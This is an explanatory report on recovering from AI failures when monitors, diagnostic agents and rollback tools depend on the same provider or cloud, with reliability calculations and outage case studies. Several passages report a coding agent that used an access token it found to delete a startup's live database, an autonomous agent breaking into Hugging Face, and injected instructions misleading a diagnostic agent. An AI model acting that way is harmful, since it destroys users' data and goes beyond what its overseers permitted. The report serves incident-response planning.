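# Recovering from AI failures when the recovery tools depend on the same AI infrastructure

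## The steps of a recovery and what each step depends on

Most organisations that use an AI model send requests over the internet to a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs the model on its servers. When the model or something around it fails, people have to bring the system back to safe working order. The recovery path is the chain of steps, tools, accounts and people they need, and it can depend on the system that failed. This problem is older than AI, but AI has added a new version of it because firms now use models to spot faults, explain them and sometimes repair them. Those models may share a provider, cloud or login system with the one that broke.

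Failures happen often enough for this to matter. The outage tracker IsAIDownNow's log *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) shows 78 minutes of errors across Anthropic's Claude models. Two days later, some users of OpenAI's ChatGPT had trouble for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to the tracker's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

### Three kinds of failure

An AI system can become unavailable, give worse answers, or take harmful actions.

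Unavailability is the easiest failure to notice, because requests return errors or nothing. In June 2025, a routine operating-system update caused many of the GPU servers that run OpenAI's models to lose their network connection. OpenAI put the peak error rate at about 35% for ChatGPT users and about 25% for programs that call the models directly. Since most requests still succeeded at the peak, a recovery tool built on those models would have worked on some attempts and failed on others, which is arguably harder to plan for than a complete outage.

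A decline in answer quality produces no error message. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, and to two related products. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third was an instruction to write less. Users complained that Claude had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began investigating in early March, but the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback, and at first neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the faults. The bug alone took over a week to identify. Anthropic withdrew the last of the three changes on 20 April.

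A model can take harmful action only if it has permission to do things. In April 2026 a coding agent, a model that works through a task by running commands, deleted the live database that the startup PocketOS kept with Railway, a cloud host. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway by Abdelwahab, explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and sent the delete command as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's systems were working normally and accepted the command as they would have from an engineer's script.

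*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, divides incidents by cause, separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. In the first hour, though, a responder usually knows only the symptom, and the symptom largely determines which repair tools still work.

### The recovery path

Recovery begins when a monitor, which can be a program, a model or a person, detects a fault and raises an alarm. Responders then diagnose the fault and get access to the system, which requires logging in, opening a management console and having permission to make changes. They stop the harm, for instance by cancelling an agent's credentials. Next they either undo the change that caused the fault, by rolling back the model, its configuration or its data to an earlier version, or switch to a fallback, which is a substitute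 model, provider or manual procedure. Finally they restart whatever has stopped and check that the system works properly. In practice the order varies, and responders often stop a system well before they know what is wrong with it.

NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), has a similar structure. It groups the work into detecting, responding and recovering, with three further functions for preparation. It covers only cybersecurity incidents, which excludes a non-malicious operating-system update that goes wrong.

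The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) extends NIST's scheme to AI and separately rates how far operators can observe what a system is doing and how far they can control it. Detection and diagnosis depend on observation, while containment and recovery depend on control. The institute warns that operators who can control a system but cannot see the cause of a fault end up taking excessive measures, such as suspending everything. Verification also depends on observation, so a broken monitor prevents both detection, the first step of a recovery, and verification, the last.

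### What the steps rest on

Any of these steps may depend on the model, the serving software that queues requests and feeds them to it, and the cloud's machines and storage. It may also depend on the network and login system that control access to those machines and storage, the build pipeline that turns source code into running software, and staff who are awake, reachable and authorised. A failure can start in any of these layers. OpenAI's failure of June 2025 began in the operating system underneath the model, and Anthropic's began in the product software around it.

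The software company Atlassian, which surveyed the owners of its thousands of services, calls a dependency hard if a service cannot operate without it (authentication, for example) and soft if the service can continue with limited capabilities (logging, for example). It also separates what a service needs to run from what it needs to be built and deployed. A soft dependency can become hard during a recovery. A website may run well enough without its logs, but an engineer may be unable to work out why it failed without them. Atlassian built a separate emergency log stream for that reason.

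Cloud engineers also distinguish between the data plane, which does the work users asked for, and the control plane, which operators use to change and manage the system. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the routing rules. In an AI service, the data plane answers requests, while the control plane handles tasks such as loading a different model version. AWS considers control planes statistically more likely to fail than data planes because they have more moving parts.

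A well-built data plane keeps working when its control plane fails. AWS's *Static stability* gives the example of a rented server, which keeps running after launch and can even reboot without the control plane. It also advises customers to plan recoveries that don't need control-plane actions, for instance by having spare servers ready instead of launching them in an emergency.

When the control plane fails, a model that is giving bad answers or taking harmful actions also keeps running, and most ways to stop or replace it depend on the control plane. Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes a control-plane failure in December 2024, when a new telemetry service overwhelmed the control plane in most of OpenAI's large clusters.

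### Shared dependencies, circular dependencies and cascades

Two things have a shared dependency when both need the same third thing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports a complaint from Crane of PocketOS that the startup's backups sat on the same storage volume as its live database, so one deletion removed both. Railway says that the backups only looked unavailable, that it keeps offsite copies, and that it later recovered all the data. But PocketOS could not get at its backups when it needed them, and it began rebuilding what it could by hand. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables two things meant to back each other up.

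A circular dependency exists when A needs B to work or start, and B needs A, directly or through other systems. In 2021 Atlassian had one between Artifactory, its registry of packaged software, and Micros, the platform that deploys most of its services. Micros deployed Artifactory, but it also needed Artifactory to deploy software and to keep running. This did no harm while both were up, but if both went down, recovery was impossible. Both could go down if two separate incidents overlapped, or if the systems lost something they shared, such as a login provider or a cloud service. Atlassian spent six months moving Artifactory onto Kubernetes, another system for running software. Kubernetes can now restore Artifactory, which can then restore Micros.

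In a cascade, one part fails and its load or its errors pass to another part, which then fails too. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, describes an example with two clusters of servers. Cluster A is handling 1,000 requests a second when cluster B fails. B's traffic moves to A, which now receives 1,200 requests a second, more than it can serve. A's servers run out of resources and begin to crash, and soon A successfully handles well under 1,000 requests a second.

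To recover from a cascade, a service may need traffic to fall far below the level it handled before. In another of Google's examples, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second crashes until only a tenth of its servers are healthy, and traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can stabilise. A second tool from a different supplier can remove a shared dependency, but it does little against a cascade if that supplier has no spare capacity.

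### An invented example

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer-service assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The assistant calls a model at a provider, P. So do the three tools that look after it:

- The alarm is a second model that grades a sample of conversations and pages an engineer when the grades drop.
- The diagnostic assistant is an incident-response agent, an AI model with tools and permission to investigate failures. It searches the logs and proposes a cause.
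- The rollback tool asks a model to compare recent versions of the assistant's instructions, pick the last-known-good version and write the change that restores it.

The retailer's login system, refund ledger and order database do not involve P.

| Step | P is unavailable | P's model gives worse answers | The assistant issues wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Fails: no grades arrive | Runs, but may miss the fault | Works if the grader sees refunds as well as text |
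| Diagnose | Agent fails; engineers read logs by hand | Runs, but may name the wrong cause | Works, unless the same input misleads the agent |
| Reach the system | Works | Works | Works |
| Stop the harm | Little to stop | Staff switch the assistant off | Staff cancel its permission to refund |
| Reverse or switch | Rollback tool fails; staff can switch provider by hand | Tool runs, but old instructions still use the worse model | Tool restores instructions but not money |
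| Restart | Waits for P or a substitute | Works | Works |
| Verify | Fails until P returns | Runs, but may pass bad answers | Works if staff compare the ledger with the orders |

When P goes down, all three tools fail too. The alarm will page someone only if it treats missing grades as a fault instead of waiting for low ones. A plain count of failed requests would detect the outage without using a model. The rollback tool would be of little help even if it worked, because every stored version of the assistant also calls P. Switching to another of P's models might not help either. The Claude errors of 23 November, for example, affected five named models and others at once.

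An AI provider's service can also be running normally but block the requests that a recovery team needs to make. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The team switched to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

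The situation in the middle column is deceptive because every tool still runs. If the retailer's own new instructions caused the decline, P's model is sound and the tools should work. If P changed something in the underlying system, the grader may have the same fault as the model it grades, and may approve the same bad answers after the rollback. The retailer cannot easily tell which of these happened.

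Two systems can share a provider without sharing a fault, though. Anthropic's changes in spring 2026 affected its toolkit for building agents but not its plain model service. If a retailer had run its assistant on the toolkit and its grader on the plain service, the grader would still have worked properly.

When the assistant issues wrong refunds, P and most of the tools still work properly. But if instructions in a customer's message misled the assistant, they could also mislead the diagnostic agent, which reads the logs containing that message. The retailer can easily stop the harm because the refund permission is narrow and staff can cancel it. PocketOS was in a worse position because its agent had picked up a token with access to the whole account, and Railway ran deletions from programs immediately, although the same deletion made from its dashboard could be undone within 48 hours.

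### Why firms build this way, and why they do not notice

The retailer could have come to depend on one provider without anyone being careless, since one provider means one contract, one set of credentials and one interface for engineers to learn. The tools are also useful. Hugging Face estimated that its model-driven analysis took hours, where such work usually takes days. Atlassian lists centralisation and standardisation among the legitimate business reasons its dependencies became tangled. Teams that had set up their own databases or chosen their own logging tools moved to a common service, and many services then relied on it.

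Technology firms also run on their own products, partly to test them. GitHub, which stores source code for software developers, keeps its own code on github.com, so it needed GitHub to deploy GitHub. It now keeps a separate mirror of the code and ready-built software for rollbacks. A model provider whose engineers use its own models to investigate outages has a similar dependency.

LaPorte (2026), in *Your Incident Response Plan Has a Dependency You Never Approved*, argues that security analysts have come to rely on AI tools that nobody formally bought, so response plans don't list these tools or include tests of what happens without them. LaPorte bases this argument on the Hugging Face case and personal experience of the industry, not on a survey, and it remains unclear how common this reliance is.

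Such a dependency is hard to notice in normal operation because every call succeeds. GitHub describes a hypothetical maintenance tool, already on the machine's disk, that checks GitHub for updates each time it runs. During a GitHub outage, the tool may hang, which would also hang the repair script that called it.

A system's label can also be misleading about what depends on it. In July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty change to a control-plane cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some models serving live users. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) records about 35 minutes of increased errors in ChatGPT's search before a rollback fixed the problem.

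Large systems also have so many connections that "no one person can hold them in their head," as Courtney Nash of the engineering firm Verica says in SC Media's *The continuity lessons of the Facebook outage* (2021). Ron Brown, of the security firm GuidePoint, adds in the same article that companies can overlook a weakness in their own systems that they would catch in a supplier's. Surveys, traffic records and deliberate shutdowns can expose some of these connections before an incident. GitHub discovered many of its own only during an incident, when they could already delay the repair.

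## How shared causes change the odds of recovery

Suppliers usually describe a tool's reliability by its availability, the share of the time that it works. But nobody needs a rollback tool for most of the year, so its owner should care about how often it works once the main system has failed. If one fault can stop both, a tool with 99.9% availability can work far less often than that when it is needed.

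### The chance that a tool works when someone needs it

Let s be the share of main-system failures whose cause also disables the recovery tool. Let u be the tool's own unavailability, meaning the fraction of the time that it is down for unrelated reasons. When the main system fails, there is a chance s that the tool has gone down with it. In the remaining 1 − s of failures, the tool is down only by coincidence, with probability u. So, reading the bar as "given that":

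P(tool fails | main system fails) = s + (1 − s)u

With s = 0.3 and u = 0.001, this comes to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.30. The tool is therefore unavailable in about 30% of the incidents it is meant to repair, almost entirely because of s.

Suppose the main system has 12 incidents a year, each lasting 20 minutes if the recovery tool works and 240 minutes if it doesn't. With a 0.3007 probability that the tool fails during an incident, the average incident lasts 20 + 220 × 0.3007 minutes, or about 86, and downtime totals 1,034 minutes a year. Without shared causes, the total would be 243 minutes.

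| Share of failures that also disable the tool (s) | Chance that the tool fails when needed | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 243 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 506 minutes |
| 0.3 | 0.301 | 1,034 minutes |
| 1 | 1 | 2,880 minutes |

If s is 0.3, eliminating all of the tool's own faults would save less than two minutes a year, while reducing s to 0.2 would save about 264 minutes.

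The problem would be hard to see in the tool's overall availability. Shared causes would disable the tool in 3.6 incidents a year on average. If it stayed down for the full 240 minutes each time, it would be unavailable for 864 minutes a year. Even with its own faults included, it would be available about 99.7% of the year.

The value of s depends on the mix of incidents and on the tool. If four of the furniture retailer's 12 incidents are outages at its model provider, P, and the other eight are its own mistakes, s is about a third for a rollback tool that calls P's model. For the order database, which doesn't use P, s is close to zero. The formula probably overstates the tool's benefit, because it treats the tool as either working or not, which leaves out partial outages such as OpenAI's in June 2025, and uses the same repair times for every incident. If the incidents that disable the tool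 are also the hardest to fix by hand, downtime will be worse than the table shows.

### Two backups with a shared weakness

Engineers in nuclear and process safety have a standard way of doing this calculation for backups, called the beta-factor model. Take two backups that each fail with probability q when called on, and let b be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause affecting both. (Engineers write it as the Greek letter beta.) Both can fail by coincidence, each for its own reasons, or together from the shared cause:

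P(both fail) = ((1 − b)q)² + bq

With q = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the probability that both backups fail is about 0.0011, of which 0.000081 comes from coincidence and 0.001 from the shared cause. This is about eleven times the 0.0001 probability for two independent backups.

A third backup adds very little protection if the shared cause disables all three. The chance of losing everything falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas with independent backups it would fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Firms that buy another copy of the same protection are mostly paying to reduce the risk that every backup fails for a separate reason, which was already small.

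Once one backup has failed, the other fails with probability b + (1 − b) × (1 − b)q, or about 11% in this example. This is the formula for recovery tools with b in place of s and (1 − b)q in place of u.

In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the model to software in nuclear control systems. They define a common-cause failure as one with both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, something that exposes several components to that cause. For instance, a faulty operating-system update is a cause, and installing it on every server on the same day is a coupling mechanism. An operator who can't prevent bad updates can still lower b by updating the recovery machines a week after the others.

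### Separately written programs can fail together

A firm might hope to bring b close to zero by using a second tool that other people wrote from scratch. N-version programming applies this idea within a single system. Several people or teams separately write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

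Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked much more thoroughly.

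Most of the 27 programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two possible arrangements. The common faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates can't explain them.

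The extra versions still helped a lot. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, which is about 18 times lower. But the rate for three would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson wrote the reply after nearly five years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students, who favoured N-version programming. The critics blamed the results on casual classroom programming and weak testing. They cited a UCLA experiment with six versions in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether the versions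 failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes caused failures on the same input.

The critics were right that the experiment was small. Its longest program had 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had set. But a NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. No comparable test supported the critics' claim that a more disciplined process would restore independence.

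Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. A version chosen at random therefore fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over the inputs that arrive in use. Two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their overall chance of failing together is the average of θ², which equals:

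(average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

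Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all versions fail on those, and none fail on the rest. One version then fails 0.5% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but the actual rate is 0.25%, a hundred times as high. Once one version has failed, there is a 50% chance that the other has too. Voting makes things worse on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If 60% of versions get an input wrong, a majority vote of three versions is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

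A misleading log or an unfamiliar fault can defeat two diagnostic tools that have no supplier, code or server in common, and the same applies when one language model checks another. Even a complete map of shared components can therefore understate s. Rehearsals may also help less than they seem to. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Similarly, two diagnostic tools that engineers tune on the same past incidents could miss the same faults.

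Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions. Language models have made it much cheaper, and people have begun to experiment with generating many programs from one specification, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well be less diverse than programs written by 27 students.

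### What nuclear regulators accept as a backup

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to judge digital backups without a reliable value for b. It is concerned that a hidden design defect could disable every redundant copy of a safety system at once, and it holds that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely this is. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guide for staff who review applications, therefore focuses on what would happen if this occurred and what would still work.

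A backup may do the same job as the digital system or a different job that also protects the plant. The applicant has to document why whatever causes the digital system to fail is unlikely to disable the backup too. If the applicant relies on diverse parts within one digital system, those parts can't share power supplies, memory or communication modules whose failure would defeat the safety function. They also can't share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. By that standard, two AI models from different companies would not count as diverse if the same deployment pipeline updated both and could break both.

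The control room also needs separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the plant achieves similar safety in another way. In the guide's example, the manual controls connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, so an operator's commands bypass it.

The NRC allows the backup to be less capable than the main system. It accepts equipment below safety grade, or action by an operator, as long as it is reliable and fast enough. The downtime example supports this approach. Suppose engineers have a 60-minute manual procedure that shares no dependencies with the main system. If they use it whenever the tool fails, expected downtime drops from 1,034 minutes a year to 384, even though s is still 0.3.

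Testing can also rule out a shared failure, but only if the applicant tests every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This is feasible for a very simple device but not for a language model.

The NRC's rules have become more flexible since it first set its policy on these failures in 1993. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), then the agency's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations to show that they had enough protection, even without any diverse automatic backup. NRC staff proposed this as an addition to the existing route, which stayed open, and the commissioners approved it with edits in May 2023.

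Under the new route, an applicant can set the probability of the shared failure to 1 and calculate how much risk this adds. The NRC treats the failure as not risk significant if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million per year. Ordinary design and testing processes are then enough. If the added risk is larger, the applicant has to justify its other protections in more detail or provide a diverse backup.

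A backup that only partly works can also be dangerous. The guide warns that if safety equipment starts only partially but the display shows that it started successfully, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started. The retailer's grading model could mislead its engineers in the same way.

### Why nobody can yet calculate s for AI systems

Decades of nuclear reporting have not produced a dependable b for digital equipment. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) cites an earlier review that found 97 relevant digital events in US plants between 2005 and 2015, of which 18 were potential or confirmed common-cause failures. That ratio, about 0.19, is not a dependable estimate of b, because some of the 18 are unconfirmed and the reports cover only events serious enough that plants had to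 report them. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) draws on a broader industry database, but 433 of the 489 hardware-related failures it counts there have no identified cause.

Model providers and their customers don't publish s. OpenAI's accounts of its outages describe some shared causes in detail, but notable outages can't show how often recovery tools worked in ordinary ones. To estimate s, a firm would need to record all its incidents, including minor ones, and which tools worked in each.

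Estimating s this way would also take many incidents. Suppose the retailer's rollback tool works in all 12 incidents in a year. At 95% confidence, s could still be as high as 0.22, which would mean about 820 minutes of expected downtime a year instead of 243. Ruling out values above 0.05 would take about 60 incidents without a shared failure, or five years at the same rate, and the retailer will probably have changed its model and tools by then. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

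Some of s doesn't need estimating. Liu and colleagues distinguish redundant parts that fail from a shared cause from a single digital failure that affects several functions, and they recommend modelling the second kind explicitly. The retailer knows that all three of its recovery tools call P, so it can set s to 1 for outages at P, much as a nuclear applicant can, and decide whether it could tolerate a four-hour repair each time. It would still have to guess how often the three tools fail together for reasons nobody has found yet.

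## Monitoring that fails together with what it watches

The furniture retailer's alarm stops working when its model provider does. Alarms that use no AI can fail in the same way, because they depend on several parts working in sequence. Software on each server takes measurements, such as the number of failed requests, and a collector sends them over the network to a database. Alert rules compare the stored numbers with thresholds. When a number crosses its threshold, a paging service phones or messages an engineer. If any of these parts fails, the engineer gets no alert, just as when nothing is wrong.

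### Where the chain can break

Software that measures a server usually runs on that server, so when the server loses its network connection, it also stops sending measurements. An alert triggered by a high error count won't fire because no errors reach it.

Collecting monitoring data depends on a network and often on other services. AWS (2021) says it runs its monitoring on an internal network, along with authorization services and parts of a control plane. During an outage on 7 December 2021, Amazon's status page warned that the problem was also affecting some of its monitoring and incident-response tools (Fortune, 2021). Customers can lose their monitoring data in a similar way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes a fault in July 2024 that caused errors and delays for nearly seven hours. The fault affected both Lambda, which runs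 customers' programs, and CloudWatch Logs, which collects their logs. A customer whose program failed could also have had trouble getting the logs needed to find out why.

The database and the alert rules can fail even when much of the system underneath is still running. On 8 March 2023, an automatic update cut the network connections of 50–60% of the machines in the Kubernetes clusters at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring. Alerting stopped completely because Datadog's software held back a result until all the data behind it had arrived, according to de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski in *Failure is inevitable*. This normally prevents false alarms. For example, a rule might count a firm's working servers by adding up a 1 from each. If half of the reports were merely late, the total would halve and the rule would fire for no reason. During the outage some data was always missing, so the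 software showed nothing. Datadog has since changed many of its products to show partial results where these are accurate.

The paging service may also run on the cloud that failed. Rootly says in *Your reliability is only as resilient as the platforms you build on* that some incident-management tools stopped working during a Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025, though Rootly sells such tools and so has an interest in the claim. That day the monitoring company Grafana (2025) warned that the outage might be affecting its alerting in every region, including for customers whose Grafana service ran on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. A firm that rents monitoring on a second cloud can still depend on the first through its monitoring supplier.

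### Airbnb's redesign

*Monitoring reliably at scale* (Allawala, May 2026) describes how Airbnb removed circular dependencies from its monitoring. The company had built its system for collecting measurements on the same infrastructure that the system monitored. For example, the measurements travelled through the service mesh, a layer of software that carries traffic between Airbnb's services, so a mesh failure could have blocked the measurements that would reveal it. Airbnb also sends orders of magnitude more monitoring data than business traffic, so a burst of measurements on the shared infrastructure could have slowed its website.

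Airbnb moved its monitoring to Kubernetes clusters that run nothing else and built a separate network path for the data. The monitoring team did not want to operate Kubernetes, so the team that runs the company's other clusters runs these too. The two teams make only one major change at a time and try it first on less important clusters, to reduce the risk that one bad change breaks both the monitoring clusters and the others. They could still fail together, because the same people maintain the same software on both.

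A second, smaller set of monitoring servers watches the main monitoring system from different machines and availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. The second set also needs monitoring, and so would a third. Airbnb used a missing-signal alarm to address this, which engineers call a dead man's switch. One alert rule fires constantly while the second set is working, and the resulting messages go to an Amazon service outside the monitoring system. If they stop arriving, Amazon's CloudWatch pages an engineer, whether the cause is a crashed server, a stalled collector or a failure to send.

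A steady signal proves that the chain can carry a message, but not that the other rules have sensible thresholds or that anyone is measuring the right thing. CloudWatch is also a dependency. During an AWS outage in November 2020, Amazon's status updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS*, mentioned delays in CloudWatch's own measurements. Such a delay could set off a false alarm or hold up a real one, depending on how the customer has configured the alarm to treat missing data. Allawala gives no figures on whether Airbnb now detects faults faster, so the case for the redesign rests on its logic.

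### Status pages

When an engineer can't tell whether a fault lies with the firm or its supplier, the supplier's status page is an obvious place to look. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon employee mistyped a command and removed too many servers from S3, the company's storage service in Northern Virginia. The fault began at 9:37 a.m., but Amazon could not update the status of individual services on its dashboard until 11:37 because the console for editing it depended on S3, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. Until then, the dashboard showed everything working normally, as eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash* reported, and Amazon posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the dashboard instead.

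Amazon then dealt with that dependency by running the console across several regions. In the November 2020 outage, staff again had trouble posting updates. *AWS Kinesis Outage Affecting Many Organizations*, a secondary account, attributes this to Cognito, a login service that the outage had impaired. In December 2021, network congestion interfered with switching the dashboard to its standby region.

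Google had a similar problem in June 2025. Its engineers began work on the outage within two minutes and found the cause within ten, but Google took about an hour to publish a first notice because the outage had also taken down the status page's infrastructure. Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), also describes customers whose own monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too, leaving them with no signal. But alerts at GitLab, a code-hosting company, fired within minutes, according to its *Incident Review*.

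Status pages can also fail by chance, as Cloudflare's did during an outage in 2025. Responders can use a status page to confirm an outage, but they should give little weight to a page that shows no problems.

### Probes from outside

An external probe is a program that runs on another company's network, sends requests as a customer would, and raises an alarm if it doesn't get the right replies. Catchpoint, which sells such probes, says its tests detected Google's outage nearly an hour before Google reported it on its status page.

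Datadog had a basic probe of this kind in March 2023. *2023-03-08 incident* (De Vesine, 2023) describes how two teams received pages eight minutes after the faulty update began. Internal automation paged one team after detecting that a single product's programs weren't restarting, and that team assumed the fault was local. The outside probe paged the team responsible for Datadog's alerting, and that team quickly recognised a much wider failure. Declaring a major incident then took about ten minutes, partly because the company's incident-management tool kept failing.

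The probe could not show how each product was doing. Datadog's engineers had lost most of their own monitoring, so they needed tens of minutes to establish whether the company was still accepting customers' data. Datadog has since promised more detailed external monitoring for each product.

A probe's independence also depends on how its alarms reach the engineer. If the probe runs on a second cloud but sends its alarms through a paging service on the first, an outage of the first cloud can still block them.

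### When the service is up but the answers are worse

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that serve Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, according to Anthropic's account in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). A probe that only checks for a reply would have missed the drop in quality.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing system started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming version of the model that could take in much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Once one request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next ones would probably go there too. About 30% of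 Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was much rarer on other clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second bug was a wrong setting introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and code contained syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

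The third came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. The code used a faster, approximate method of finding the most probable candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The bug's behaviour changed with unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were on, so engineers could change the behaviour by trying to observe it.

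The routing bug ran for 24 days before complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and Anthropic began to deploy a fix six days later. The wrong setting lasted about eight days. The compiler bug lasted about ten days in Haiku 3.5 and 18 in Opus 3. Anthropic also had difficulty telling when it had finished the repairs. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), it listed the compiler bug as resolved on 9 September, then added three days later that Opus 3 also had the bug.

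Anthropic's standard tests of its models did not show the decline that users described. The tests weren't sensitive enough, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still reach the right answer. The company also didn't run its quality tests continuously on the live system, where the misrouting happened.

To protect privacy, Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback, and this made it harder to examine the bad answers directly. The complaints engineers could read seemed to contradict each other, because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes, and nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's change to traffic.

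InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. The criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, since a test comparing the approximate method with an exact one would have checked the faulty part directly. But the method failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the test would have had to include those. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

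### Ways to notice a quiet decline

One remedy is to send the live service fixed questions at regular intervals and compare its replies with stored answers. Engineers can read every reply because the questions contain no user data. Small faults take many questions to find. Suppose the model normally answers 90% of the questions correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If a fault misroutes 16% of requests, the score falls to 85.2%, and about 270 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the fault, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it misroutes 0.8% of requests, the score falls only to 89.76%, and the same test needs about 97,000 questions. Sticky routing makes faults even harder to find, because a hundred questions in one session may all reach the same server.

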